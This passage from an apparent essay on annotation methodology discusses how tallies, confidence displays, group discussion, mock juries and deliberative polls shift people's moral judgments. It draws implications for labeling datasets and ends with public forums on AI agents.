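When the display showed only how certain each side was, people weakened their judgments 18.5% of the time if the other side was more certain than their own and 5.3% of the time if it wasn't. When the display also showed how opinion was split, people still weakened their judgments less when their own side was more certain, but the other side's certainty no longer had a clear effect. Chen and colleagues suggest that confident allies may help a minority resist the majority.

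The direct evidence about minorities is weaker than this suggests. Minority judgments weakened 27.3% of the time when people saw only the split. The rate was 18.1% when people also saw that their own side was at least as certain as the other, and 20.3% when they saw that it was less certain, a difference that is not significant. Most of the drop therefore occurred even when the other side was more certain. The certainty figures may have drawn attention away from the split, or learning that many people on their own side were certain may have been enough to keep some people from weakening their judgments, even when a larger share of the other side was certain.

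Chen and colleagues assigned people to arms at random, but they took the certainty figures from each post's real comments, so the figures may not have caused any difference in how often participants changed their verdicts. Commenters may sound certain because their side has the better case, which would also give participants on that side less reason to change. Showing randomly chosen certainty figures for the same post would separate the two explanations, but it would mean deceiving participants.

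If confident allies help people stick to their verdicts, they help mistaken people as much as anyone. Readers who missed the grandmother's money, as Omar did, would probably sound certain, because the case looks simple without it. Showing Omar that 88% of the people who agreed with him were certain would discourage him from rereading the post.

### When deferring to the majority is rational

Changing one's mind because others disagree can be reasonable. The philosopher David Christensen, in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), imagines two friends who each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers. If they are equally good at arithmetic, each should become less confident, because the other's answer is evidence of a mistake. The same reasoning could apply to a rater who finds that most people reject her verdict.

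How much a rater should revise her judgment after seeing other raters' verdicts depends on how independent those raters are. Suppose that she and 20 others are each right 60% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that both verdicts were equally likely beforehand. She answers "not at fault", and the others favor "at fault" by 12 to 8. Counting her own label, "at fault" leads by three votes, 12 to 9. Each vote of that lead multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the odds for "at fault" are 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1. That gives "at fault" a 77% chance of being right, so she should change her label.

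Suppose that 400 people have voted and "at fault" leads by 240 to 160. The same calculation gives odds of tens of trillions to one, which is absurd for a question on which 160 people disagree, because it assumes that the voters' errors are independent. If those errors had a correlation of 0.2, the 400 votes would carry about as much information as five independent ones. The 60–40 split would then count roughly as three votes to two. Her own vote would make it three all, and she would have no reason to prefer either verdict.

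Reddit commenters can read one another's verdicts before they post, so their verdicts are not independent. Chen and colleagues counted comments instead of upvotes partly because upvotes tend to concentrate on the majority verdict. Their display gave participants no way to judge how much the commenters had influenced one another, so participants could not have known how much weight to give the percentages.

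The argument for deferring also assumes that the others are more often right than wrong. The two friends can check this with a calculator or past bills, but a rater has no answer key to show whether Reddit users judge family disputes well. If a post misleads most of its readers, deferring to even a large majority leads to the wrong verdict. If there is no correct answer, the majority's view is not evidence of one, though it may still prompt a rater to reread the post or reconsider.

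### Running tallies and earlier labels

Even when it is rational for a rater to defer to the majority, doing so is usually bad for the project. The researchers already have the other raters' labels and can combine them. They are paying for one more person's reading of the case, and if she copies the majority, they count the same evidence twice. If they want to measure what people currently think, they need her own view, even if she would be wise to doubt it.

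A running tally makes this worse, because early labels influence all the later ones. Suppose 25 raters label a post one after another, and each would be right 70% of the time when judging alone. Each follows their own judgment until one verdict leads by two, after which everyone chooses the leading verdict. Economists call this an information cascade. The final majority is right about 84% of the time, no better than five independent raters, whereas the majority of 25 independent raters would be right 98% of the time. On 58% of posts, the first two raters agree and so all 25 labels are the same, including 9% of posts where all 25 are wrong.

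Real raters defer much less than this. In the split-only arm, nearly three quarters of minority judgments did not weaken. But even mild deference distorts an estimate of opinion. If a tool shows a 60–40 split and a tenth of the minority switches sides, the new labels will split 64–36, and hiring more raters will not remove the error. Inter-annotator agreement will also rise, even though the raters saw no reasons for either verdict.

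Labeling tools should therefore hide tallies, earlier labels and other raters' confidence until a rater has submitted an answer. If the rater later revises that answer, the tool should keep a record of the first one. Tools should do the same for a second rater who checks the first rater's work.

A project can still use disagreement to catch mistakes. It could ask raters to reread a disputed post without telling them which side they are on, and mix in some undisputed posts so that raters can infer little from being asked. Omar would get a second chance to notice the grandmother's money, and Lena would not find out that she was outnumbered.

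## Group polarization and mock juries

When most members of a group lean the same way before a discussion, they often lean further that way after it. Psychologists call this group polarization. The name is slightly misleading, because the members move in the same direction rather than splitting into opposing camps.

In an invented example, ten raters score how wrong it was for the sister to put the grandmother's money towards a flat, from 1 (not wrong at all) to 7 (extremely wrong). They discuss the case in two groups of five and then score it again in private.

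| | Ratings before | Mean | Ratings after | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter group | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5.0 | 5, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5.8 |
| Milder group | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.0 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 2.2 |

Each group's mean moved away from the midpoint of 4, which is group polarization. Ratings within each group also moved closer together, while the gap between the two groups grew from 2.0 points to 3.6. The mean of all ten ratings stayed at 4.0, so the overall mean doesn't reflect these changes. Someone who checked only agreement within groups would conclude that the discussions had gone well.

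Convergence and polarization can occur separately. If everyone in the stricter group had settled on 5, the group would have converged without polarizing. If everyone in it had gone up by one point, the group would have polarized, but its members would still have disagreed as much as before. Two groups that start on the same side of the midpoint can both polarize and stay equally far apart.

An ordinary compromise can also look like polarization. Suppose five raters start at 2, 5, 6, 6 and 6, with a mean of 5, and agree on the middle rating, 6. The group label is one point above their mean only because the group ignored one outlier. Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing the group label with the median of the first ratings.

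### From risky choices to attitudes

In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student at MIT, asked people to advise characters who faced a risky choice, such as an engineer who could leave a secure job for a better-paid one at a new firm that might fail. Participants named the lowest chance of success at which the character should take the risk. Groups accepted a lower chance of success than their members had accepted alone. Other researchers replicated this "risky shift" but also found scenarios in which groups became more cautious.

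*The Group as a Polarizer of Attitudes* (Moscovici and Zavalloni, 1969) showed that the effect did not depend on risk. French secondary-school students gave private opinions about President de Gaulle and about Americans, agreed on group answers and then gave private opinions again. Their mildly favorable views of de Gaulle became more favorable, and their mildly unfavorable views of Americans became more unfavorable. The shift persisted in private, so the students had not merely given way to one another.

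Myers and Kaplan (1976) found the same pattern in *Group-Induced Polarization in Simulated Juries*. Students who discussed traffic cases became harsher towards defendants who seemed guilty and more lenient towards those who seemed innocent.

### Persuasive arguments and social comparison

One explanation is that group members hear new arguments for the side they already favor. Suppose there are five reasons to blame the sister and two to excuse her. Each rater has thought of two reasons to blame her and one to excuse her, a margin of one. If the raters have thought of all seven reasons between them and share them, the margin rises to three. Everyone then judges her more severely, even though no one has changed their judgment to conform to the group.

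Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur tested this theory in 1975 by telling people what others had chosen in a dilemma. People shifted if they then wrote down arguments about the same dilemma, but not if they wrote about a different one. Knowing the others' choices seemed to matter only when people had a chance to work out the reasons behind them.

The other main explanation is social comparison. People like to think they hold an admired value at least as strongly as their peers. A rater who considers herself strict about family obligations may find that the others are just as strict and raise her rating to stay ahead of them. This theory predicts that people will shift after learning only the others' positions. David Myers found such a shift in 1978, and Chen and colleagues' Reddit tallies made many people surer of their verdicts without showing them any arguments. Burnstein and Vinokur could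 reply that seeing a tally prompts people to think of arguments for themselves, which makes the two theories hard to separate.

In *Group Polarization* (1986), Daniel Isenberg combined the results of studies published between 1974 and 1982 and concluded that social comparison and persuasive arguments both contribute to polarization, with persuasive arguments tending to have the larger effect. Their relative importance also depends on the question. In mock juries that Martin Kaplan and Charles Miller ran in 1987, members relied mainly on facts and arguments when they set compensation for a loss. When they set punitive damages, a task that resembles moral labeling, they appealed more to what the other members wanted, especially if the verdict had to be unanimous.

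### Mock juries and punitive damages

A US court can order a defendant to pay punitive damages, which are meant as punishment, on top of compensation for the harm. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared outrage and erratic awards*, asked people eligible for jury service to judge personal injury cases individually. The participants largely agreed on how outrageous the defendant's behavior was and how severe the punishment should be. Their dollar awards were much more erratic, and remained so when the researchers combined individual answers into artificial juries.

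In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) ran more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 citizens, about six per jury, to study the effect of discussion. Each juror first privately recorded a judgment, either as a punishment rating from 0 (none) to 8 (extremely severe) or as a sum of money. The jurors then discussed the case and tried to reach a unanimous verdict, which the researchers compared with the median of the jurors' initial judgments.

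*Deliberating about Dollars* reports that discussion polarized the ratings in the usual way, raising high ratings and lowering low ones. The dollar verdicts were systematically higher than the median juror's first figure, which the researchers call a severity shift. In 27% of juries, the award was at least as high as the largest sum any member had favored before discussion.

Simple averaging could explain part of such a shift. Suppose six jurors privately favor $20,000, $100,000, $200,000, $300,000, $1 million and $5 million. The median is $250,000, but the mean is about $1.1 million, so a jury that averaged its members' figures would award more than four times the median. However, averaging cannot produce an award above the highest juror's figure, and it can match that figure only if all the jurors start out in agreement, so averaging alone cannot explain many of the 27%.

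Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman attribute the shift to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. For example, a juror who wants a larger award can say that a big company will hardly notice $100,000, but there is no equally simple way to show that $100,000 is enough.

This can't be a general advantage for severity, because discussion lowered the low ratings. The asymmetry seems to be specific to money. A company's wealth is a reason to make it pay more, but not obviously a reason to rate its conduct as worse. Firm size also strongly affected awards in the 1998 experiment.

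Dollar awards are also harder to agree on than ratings. The rating scale stops at 8 and has labels that indicate roughly what each number means, whereas dollars have no upper limit, and equally outraged jurors may translate their outrage into very different sums. Someone who proposes $5 million is therefore hard to refute. Discussion made the awards even less predictable, although many people would expect six jurors to moderate one another.

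*Punitive Damages*, a 2002 book by Sunstein, Reid Hastie and three colleagues, collects experiments with more than 600 mock juries and 8,000 citizens. Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* lists among the book's main findings that deliberation increased the size and variability of awards. These results suited companies that faced large awards, including Exxon, which had partly funded the research. In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), the US Supreme Court named both the book and the 2000 article and declined to rely on them because of that funding. The funding makes independent replication more valuable, though it doesn't show that the results are wrong.

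In criminal cases, jurors who favor acquittal can have the easier argument because they only have to raise a reasonable doubt. Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr (1988), in *Asymmetric Influence in Mock Jury Deliberation*, found that evenly split juries were more likely to acquit than convict when the instructions required proof beyond reasonable doubt. This tendency disappeared under the weaker standard of proof that civil courts use.

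Labeling guidelines could have the same effect. If they tell raters to choose "at fault" only when the poster is clearly to blame, anyone who prefers "not at fault" can say that the case isn't clear. A project could look for this bias by checking whether panels that start out evenly divided usually settle on the same label.

### Liberals and conservatives in Colorado

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, put 63 citizens in groups that were like-minded from the start, whereas the jury experiments did not select for agreement. Participants came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, and met with others from their own city. The groups discussed climate policy, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples.

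The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* reports that diversity within the groups fell while the division between the cities grew, as in the example of the stricter and milder raters. According to *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), a later article by the same researchers, even people's anonymous opinions became more extreme and more alike, so public conformity can't account for the whole change.

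Many people in Colorado Springs were neutral about an international climate treaty before the discussion and opposed it afterwards, so the group was not strengthening a view they already held. They may have heard arguments that appealed to their conservatism, or adopted the position they thought a conservative group should hold.

The experiment is small, because 63 people in groups of about six provide only about ten groups. It also had no mixed groups and no people who answered twice without a discussion, so it can't show how much of the change came from talking to like-minded people in particular. (James Fishkin, who developed the deliberative poll, objects that the groups lacked the balanced materials and moderators that he uses.)

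A labeling project could create similar conditions by accident if it formed a separate panel for each country. Discussion could widen small differences between the panels, and researchers might mistake the result for deep cultural disagreement. Comparing the independent labels from each country would show how large the differences were before anyone talked.

### Like-minded groups and moral dilemmas

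More recently, Sobeh, Vakrat and Shamay‐Tsoory (2025), in *Interbrain Synchrony Mitigates Extremism Within Echo Chambers*, used moral dilemmas and let like-minded groups arise by chance. They analyzed 188 people whom they had randomly placed in 47 groups of four. Participants read ten dilemmas similar to the trolley problem and privately rated the utilitarian solution from 1 (completely inappropriate) to 8 (completely appropriate). Each group then had 140 seconds to discuss a dilemma and agree on a rating, and its members then rated the solution again in private.

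Sobeh and colleagues called a group homogeneous on a dilemma if all four members started on the same side of the scale, so the same group could be homogeneous on one dilemma and divided on the next. Private ratings moved an average of 0.19 points towards the nearest end of the scale after discussions in homogeneous groups, and 0.19 points away from it after discussions in divided groups. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but both shifts were small. If only one member of a group moved by one point, the group's average would shift by 0.25 points.

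The measure also doesn't quite capture group polarization, because it records how close each rating is to the nearest end of the scale. Someone who changes from 5 to 1 counts as three points more extreme, even though they have switched sides. A group could therefore reverse its opinion and still appear to have strengthened it.

Random grouping avoided a problem with observing political groups or online forums, where people with strong views may seek out others who share them. But the researchers could not assign how much a group's members agreed before discussion, since that depended on their existing views. Clear-cut dilemmas produce more unanimous groups than difficult ones, and people might become surer about a clear-cut dilemma simply by considering it twice. The statistical model partly addressed this objection by allowing for differences between dilemmas. A comparison group that rated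 everything twice without discussion would have addressed it more fully.

Recordings of the discussions help explain the shift. Independent coders noted whether people argued for both sides.

| Members on each side at the start | Share of discussions with arguments for both sides |
|---|---|
| Four to none | 28% |
| Three to one | 60% |
| Two to two | 75% |

Members of homogeneous groups usually heard arguments for only one side, as persuasive-arguments theory predicts. The three-to-one groups are more worrying for a labeling project because in 40% of their discussions, nobody argued for one of the two sides, even though someone in the group had favored each. Sobeh and colleagues suspect that some dissenters censored themselves. This is a further reason to have raters read out written considerations before anyone argues for a verdict.

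The participants also wore headsets that measured blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. When activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex was more synchronized across a group, the difference between homogeneous and divided groups was smaller. Sobeh and colleagues warn against reading this as causal. Synchrony could reflect a more open discussion instead of producing one.

Polarization is less likely when raters come from a varied pool. Navajas's groups in Buenos Aires, which formed without regard to opinion, did not consistently become more extreme. The risk also varies from post to post. If 90% of potential raters lean the same way on a post, 59% of randomly formed panels of five will be unanimous from the start. If the population splits 60–40, only about 9% will be. Discussion among unanimous panels will mostly exaggerate ratings on posts where a large majority of raters already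 agree. That does little harm to a dataset of yes-or-no verdicts, but it could seriously distort one that records how wrong each act was.

### Online juries that met twice

Polarization can also make a group look reliable. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) tested whether the same jury would judge similar cases the same way. Jurors who recognized one another might repeat their earlier verdict just because they remembered agreeing on it, so the researchers changed the pseudonyms that participants saw. This allowed a jury to meet again without knowing it.

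Juries were as consistent as individuals, although earlier work had suggested that small accidents early in a conversation would lead the same jury to different verdicts. Hu and colleagues attribute this consistency partly to group polarization, because juries reached consensus by hardening the opinion of their initial majority. Combining members' views without discussion gave less consistent results.

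A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose each of five jurors gives the same verdict on two similar cases 80% of the time. If they vote without discussion and split three to two on the first case, the majority verdict will be the same on the second case only 65% of the time, because a single switch can reverse it. If the first vote is unanimous, the majority verdict will be the same 94% of the time. So if discussion of the first case persuades both dissenters, and they apply their new view to the second, the jury becomes much more consistent, even if no juror understands either case better.

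The original majority could have been wrong. If three jurors had missed the line about the grandmother's money and persuaded the other two that it didn't matter, the jury would probably repeat its mistake on the next similar post. Consistency helps people who want similar cases to have similar outcomes, but it doesn't show that the outcomes are good.

Hu and colleagues found that groups and individuals were equally consistent. JD Supra, a legal commentary site, goes further than the study when it concludes that groups are more likely to be consistent.

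For a dataset, it matters more whether a different jury would have reached the same verdict. Suppose that 55% of potential raters think the sister is not at fault, and that juries of five always adopt the view of their initial majority and never change it. Then 59% of juries will say "not at fault" and 41% "at fault", so two juries chosen at random will agree only 52% of the time. Reconvening one jury cannot reveal this disagreement, because that jury will always repeat its verdict. A project can measure it by giving some posts to several separate juries.

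The online setting is probably not a reason to dismiss the result. ABA Journal's *Jurors are as attentive, engaged during online proceedings as those in courtroom* describes a comparison of 24 in-person and 30 online mock juries that considered the same civil trial. The two formats gave nearly identical results on most measures. Jurors who know each other only by changing pseudonyms may still behave differently from those who can see each other's faces.

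### When a shift is justified

Polarization can be justified. Suppose five raters start at even odds that the sister is at fault, and each has separate evidence that raises their confidence to 60%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 1.5, so together they raise the odds to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1. After sharing their evidence, all five should be about 88% confident. If they had all relied on the same line of the post, they should have stayed at 60%.

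This defense works better for confidence than for ratings of wrongness. Five people who each have separate grounds for thinking an act mildly wrong have reason to become more confident that it is mildly wrong, but not to call it very wrong. To move from 5 to 6 on the scale, they would need to learn something that makes the act worse, for example that the brother had asked for the money and his sister had lied to him. A project that collects a single number can't tell these changes apart, so it should ask for wrongness and confidence separately.

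Groups that move in opposite directions are also a problem for the reply. If there is a correct answer on same-sex civil unions, the discussions in Boulder and Colorado Springs can't both have brought people closer to it. People in both cities may still have responded sensibly to the arguments they heard. The fault would then lie in the selection of arguments, since neither city's groups heard the best case for the other side.

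Researchers could test this by collecting independent labels and then randomly assigning raters to like-minded or mixed groups that discuss the same posts. Other raters would work alone and read all the groups' arguments without seeing who made them or how many people favored each verdict. If the arguments justify the shift in a like-minded group, the raters working alone should move in the same direction. If like-minded groups move toward opposite ends of the scale while the raters working alone stay in between, the groups' composition is the more likely cause. Some posts should contain an easily missed detail that changes the verdict, so that the researchers know in advance which direction is an improvement.

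## Deliberative polls

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people, briefs them, has them discuss the issues and question experts, and then surveys them again. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed the method to find out what the public would think about an issue given the time and information to consider it properly. Most of these polls have been about public policy, but many policy questions, such as how many refugees a country should accept, are partly moral.

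Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the procedure, which runs as follows:

1. The organizers draw a random sample and survey it before anyone has seen any material.
2. They write a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, and a committee whose members disagree about the issues checks it for balance.
3. The participants meet, usually for a long weekend, and the organizers assign them at random to small groups. Trained moderators take each group through the arguments on both sides without revealing their own views.
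4. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who hold different views, and the experts answer them in front of all the participants.
5. Everyone fills in the original questionnaire again, confidentially. There is no vote or show of hands at any point.
6. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without the briefing or the discussions.

Groups in a deliberative poll have to agree on what to ask the experts but not on an answer, so Lena could have kept her view without delaying the others.

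### America in One Room

The best-known recent poll, America in One Room, took place in Dallas in September 2019. From Thursday afternoon to Sunday lunchtime, 526 registered voters discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. All but three completed the second questionnaire. The control group had 844 voters from the same survey panel.

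Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 as extremely polarized. On each of the 26, at least 15% of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans the other, and most people who took a side were on their own party's side. The table gives average ratings for four of these proposals before and after the weekend.

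| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |

The average gap between the parties across all 26 proposals fell from 3.9 points to 3.0. On nine proposals, the two parties' averages started on opposite sides of the midpoint and ended on the same side. The control group hardly changed. By Fishkin and colleagues' count, the parties came together significantly on 20 of the 26 proposals relative to the control group. That count includes the trade agreement, where the gap did not shrink significantly but both parties ended up in favor. The parties moved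 significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that had been less polarized.

On seven of the 26 proposals, including three in the table, Democrats and Republicans moved significantly in the same direction. Simple compromise cannot explain this, because it would have moved them in opposite directions. Support for the newborns' bond fell in both parties, and Democrats said they were worried about the cost of some of the economic proposals. The participants seem to have heard arguments that many of them had not considered before. A smaller gap between the parties also doesn't always mean more moderate opinions, since Democrats became more strongly opposed to cutting refugee numbers while Republicans moved towards them.

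People who started at 0 or 10 moved closer together on all 26 proposals. Some of this was inevitable, because a person who first answers 10 can only stay there or come down. But they also converged significantly more than in the control group on all 26, so answering twice does not fully explain the change. *Deliberation Can Save Democracy*, a later account by the organizers in Persuasion, says that all 26 proposals showed significant depolarization, but in the 2021 results this is true only of people who started at 0 or 10.

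The control group does not rule out every other explanation. People who will spend a weekend in Dallas talking about politics may be more open to persuasion than people who only fill in questionnaires. Participants also came to like the other party more, with Democrats' feelings towards Republicans warming by 13 points on a 100-point scale and Republicans' feelings towards Democrats by 14. Someone who has spent three days with friendly opponents may find those opponents' opinions more reasonable without having heard a better argument. Some of the effects faded in later surveys, although Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues found in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024) that participants voted differently from the control group a year later.

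### Do small groups distort opinion?

Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for three unwanted effects of group discussion in 21 deliberative polls held between 1994 and 2009, mostly in Britain and the United States. They examined 2,601 group-issue pairs and converted all opinions to a scale from 0 to 1. A group homogenized if its members' opinions became less spread out, and polarized if its average moved towards the end of the scale it started nearer to. The third effect, which they call domination, occurred if the group's average moved towards the initial opinions of its socially advantaged members.

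| What happened to the group | Share of pairs | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions became less spread out | 59.5% | standard deviation fell by 0.013 |
| Average moved towards the nearer end of the scale | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Average moved towards the men's initial opinion | 46.4% | 0.008 |
| Average moved towards the better-educated members' initial opinion | 44.7% | −0.013 |
| Average moved towards the higher-income members' initial opinion | 48.5% | 0.000 |

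A minus sign means that groups moved the other way on average. A fall of 0.013 is about 5% for a group whose standard deviation started at 0.25. When Becker's participants saw one another's numerical estimates, the spread fell by 43%. So discussion does not have to make people's views much more alike, at least when nobody asks them to agree.

The participants did change their minds. The average person moved by 0.203, equivalent to about 1.2 points on a wrongness scale from 1 to 7, and the average group's mean moved by 0.092. Luskin and colleagues argue that social pressure would have produced homogenization, polarization and domination far more than half the time. If people weighed the arguments on their merits, there would be no strong reason to expect any of the three. The researchers take the lack of a strong pattern as a sign that people mostly did weigh the arguments this way.

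Random changes would also produce no strong pattern, because a randomly drifting group would move towards the nearer extreme about half the time. But individuals' random changes would largely cancel out within a group. With about 15 people per group and individual changes of the reported size, a group's mean would move by only about 0.05. The actual figure was 0.092, which suggests that members were responding to something they had in common. That could have been good arguments or a slanted briefing.

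The measure of polarization also treats a group that starts at 0.52 like one that starts at 0.80, although persuasive-arguments theory predicts little movement in an evenly divided group. Because some people answer inconsistently, a group whose first average is extreme partly by chance will tend to look more moderate the second time. This could hide a little real polarization, and the analysis has no groups that answered twice without a discussion for comparison. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of how opinions change in deliberation, warns that standard polarization measures may miss complex changes in a group's opinions. Still, the results rule out the strong, regular polarization that Sunstein describes.

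### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

Discussion can make opinions easier to combine even if people still disagree. Suppose Ruth, Grace and Lena have to decide how much a sister should repay of her brother's share of the grandmother's money, and each ranks three options.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | all of it | half | nothing |
| Grace | half | nothing | all of it |
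| Lena | nothing | all of it | half |

Lena still thinks that a dead relative's wish doesn't bind anyone. But if it does, she thinks it covers the whole sum, so repaying half makes the least sense to her. In pairwise votes, "all" beats "half" by two votes to one, "half" beats "nothing", and "nothing" beats "all". Whichever option the three choose, a majority prefers another. This is Condorcet's paradox, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

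The paradox cannot arise if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be arranged in a line so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favorite in either direction. Ruth's and Grace's rankings fit the order nothing, half, all, but Lena's doesn't, because she likes the middle option least. No other order works for all three, because each option is somebody's last choice, so whichever one is in the middle will be ranked last by someone.

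Now suppose that, after a discussion, Lena starts to see the question as how much the sister owes. She still prefers "nothing", but ranks "half" above "all". "Half" now beats each of the other options two votes to one. The three women's first choices haven't changed, and they agree no more than before about what the sister should do, but a majority vote now has a stable winner. With an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, that winner is always the favorite of the person in the middle of the line.

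List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) call this kind of agreement "meta-agreement" in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*. In their example, people choosing between coal, gas and wind power may come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and cleanliness. They can then place the three in the same order along that trade-off while disagreeing about which is best.

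Perfect single-peakedness is unlikely in a large group, so List and colleagues measured the largest share of people whose rankings fit a single line. In the example, this share rises from two thirds of the group to all of it. It also rose in the deliberative polls they studied, although agreement on the answer generally did not. The increase was larger on issues that had received less public attention, and among participants who knew more at the end. The link with knowledge suggests that people had thought about the options, but they could also have adopted the ranking of politicians they identify with.

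This benefit is limited in moral labeling. A choice between two options, such as "at fault" and "not at fault", cannot produce a cycle. The four Reddit verdicts don't form a natural line because they combine two questions, whether the poster is at fault and whether the other person is. Single-peakedness is more useful when raters rank several responses to a case. A record of first choices alone would show no effect of the discussion between Ruth, Grace and Lena. A common line can also leave out a reasonable view, as it left out Lena's opinion that half is the worst answer.

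### Briefing or discussion?

Participants in a deliberative poll read a briefing, talk to one another, hear experts and spend several days thinking about the issues. Comparing their first and last answers cannot show which of these changed their minds. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues tried to find out by running an experiment inside a 2002 poll of 133 people from the New Haven area. Its two topics were whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share tax revenue from new businesses.

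Before the weekend, the organizers sent out briefing materials. Eight groups then discussed the airport first and eight discussed revenue sharing first. Everyone filled in the questionnaire again before the groups switched topics. By then, all the participants could have read and talked informally about both issues, but each had formally discussed only one. The difference between the two sets of groups on each issue therefore estimates the effect of formally discussing it.

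The sessions accounted for much of the change in opinion on revenue sharing, but not on the airport. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary of the experiment, suggests that this is because the airport was a far more prominent issue, which people had already heard about and discussed. This explanation is plausible, but two issues are too few to test it. The sessions also combined group discussion with questions to experts, so the experiment cannot show how much participants learned from one another and how much from the experts.

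Fishkin and colleagues cite this experiment, along with a later one by Justin Sandefur and others, as evidence that people who only receive information change their opinions little or not at all. That fits the result on revenue sharing better than the result on the airport, where the formal session did not explain most of the change. To isolate the effect of discussion, organizers would have to randomly assign some people to the briefing alone, some to the briefing and the experts, and some to the briefing, the experts, and discussion. If a written list of considerations produced most of the change, labeling projects could use one without paying raters to talk.

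A shared briefing also limits the benefit of a large sample. In America in One Room, 523 people finished, divided into about 40 groups. If opinions had a correlation of 0.05 within each group, these people would provide as much information as about 330 independent ones, which is still a large sample. But if the briefing left out a strong argument for one side, all the groups would probably miss it, and adding more groups would not help.

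### Fishkin's reply to Sunstein

Sunstein (2009) presents the polarization that Moscovici and Zavalloni found among French students as a general fact of social life, and his own experiment in Colorado supports this. Fishkin and colleagues reply that Sunstein's two explanations for polarization, a one-sided supply of arguments and comparison with one's peers, depend on conditions that a deliberative poll avoids. Its briefing, moderators and experts supply arguments for both sides, and participants never have to tell the group what they have decided.

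Luskin and colleagues list three differences between deliberative polls and other formats. The polls don't ask groups for a decision, they discourage people from announcing their overall position, and they form groups at random from a random sample. The French students, by contrast, had to agree on group answers, and the Colorado groups were like-minded by design.

Other experiments suggest that the mix of people in a group matters more than confidential questionnaires. The French students and the people in Colorado became more extreme even in private, so confidentiality is probably not enough to prevent polarization. Sobeh's groups all had to agree on a rating, but on average only the like-minded ones became more extreme. Navajas's groups were not sorted by opinion and did not consistently polarize, even though they had no briefing or moderator.

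A moderator and rules may also keep discussion from making like-minded groups more extreme. Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Kimmo Grönlund (2019) had like-minded people in Finland talk either freely or with a moderator and rules. Opinions became more extreme in the free discussions but not in the moderated ones.

Sunstein's and Fishkin's findings are therefore compatible, because they cover different conditions. Sunstein's concern people who already agree and share the arguments they know, while Fishkin's concern discussions where organizers bring in opponents and the missing arguments. An ordinary panel of raters has no moderator or briefing, so it hears opposing arguments only if its members disagree.

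### Polls about AI systems

Companies and researchers have recently used deliberative polls to ask how AI systems should behave. In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States took part in a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), the participants considered how people should use such agents and where agents are most valuable. Meta ran the forum with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and companies including Microsoft, Cohere and PayPal. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute (2026) has announced another round with more companies.

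A month earlier, the same laboratory, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, held the poll on regulation described in *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. It asked 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado about the proposals in Colorado's AI law, which covers algorithms that make decisions about people. It compared their answers with those of control groups.

Meta's two earlier forums are closer to the work of labeling a chatbot's behavior. The first was about chatbots. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that most participants in each country accepted chatbots that seem human, as long as users know they are talking to a machine. Participants in the second forum considered how agents should offer "proactive, personalized experiences" and how agents and users should interact (Stanford CDDRL, *Industry-Wide Deliberative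 Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*). They supported agents that remember earlier conversations, especially if users can see and control what the agents keep.

These results are general rules, and people who agree on a rule can still disagree about a case. A chatbot may tell its users at the start that it is a machine and later tell a lonely user that it missed him. One rater could say the chatbot has met the condition, and another that the later message undermines it. The poll would not settle their disagreement. Who chooses the questions also matters, since companies that sell AI agents have an interest in asking how people want to use them rather than whether people want them at all.

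### From policies to individual cases

The full procedure is far too slow for most labeling projects. If each of the five topics at America in One Room took one 90-minute group discussion and one 90-minute session with experts, participants spent 15 hours on 47 proposals, or about 19 minutes on each. At that rate, each rater would need about 160 hours, or four working weeks, to label 500 Reddit posts.

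Some parts of the procedure are easy to adopt. A project can assign raters to panels at random, ask for private labels before and after discussion, and tell panels that they don't have to agree. A balanced briefing is harder to provide. In a deliberative poll, a committee checks the briefing, whereas a Reddit post comes from one of the people in the dispute, and nobody has asked the brother or the parents for their side. Experts can explain what a trade agreement would do, but it is less clear who would count as an expert on what siblings owe each other.

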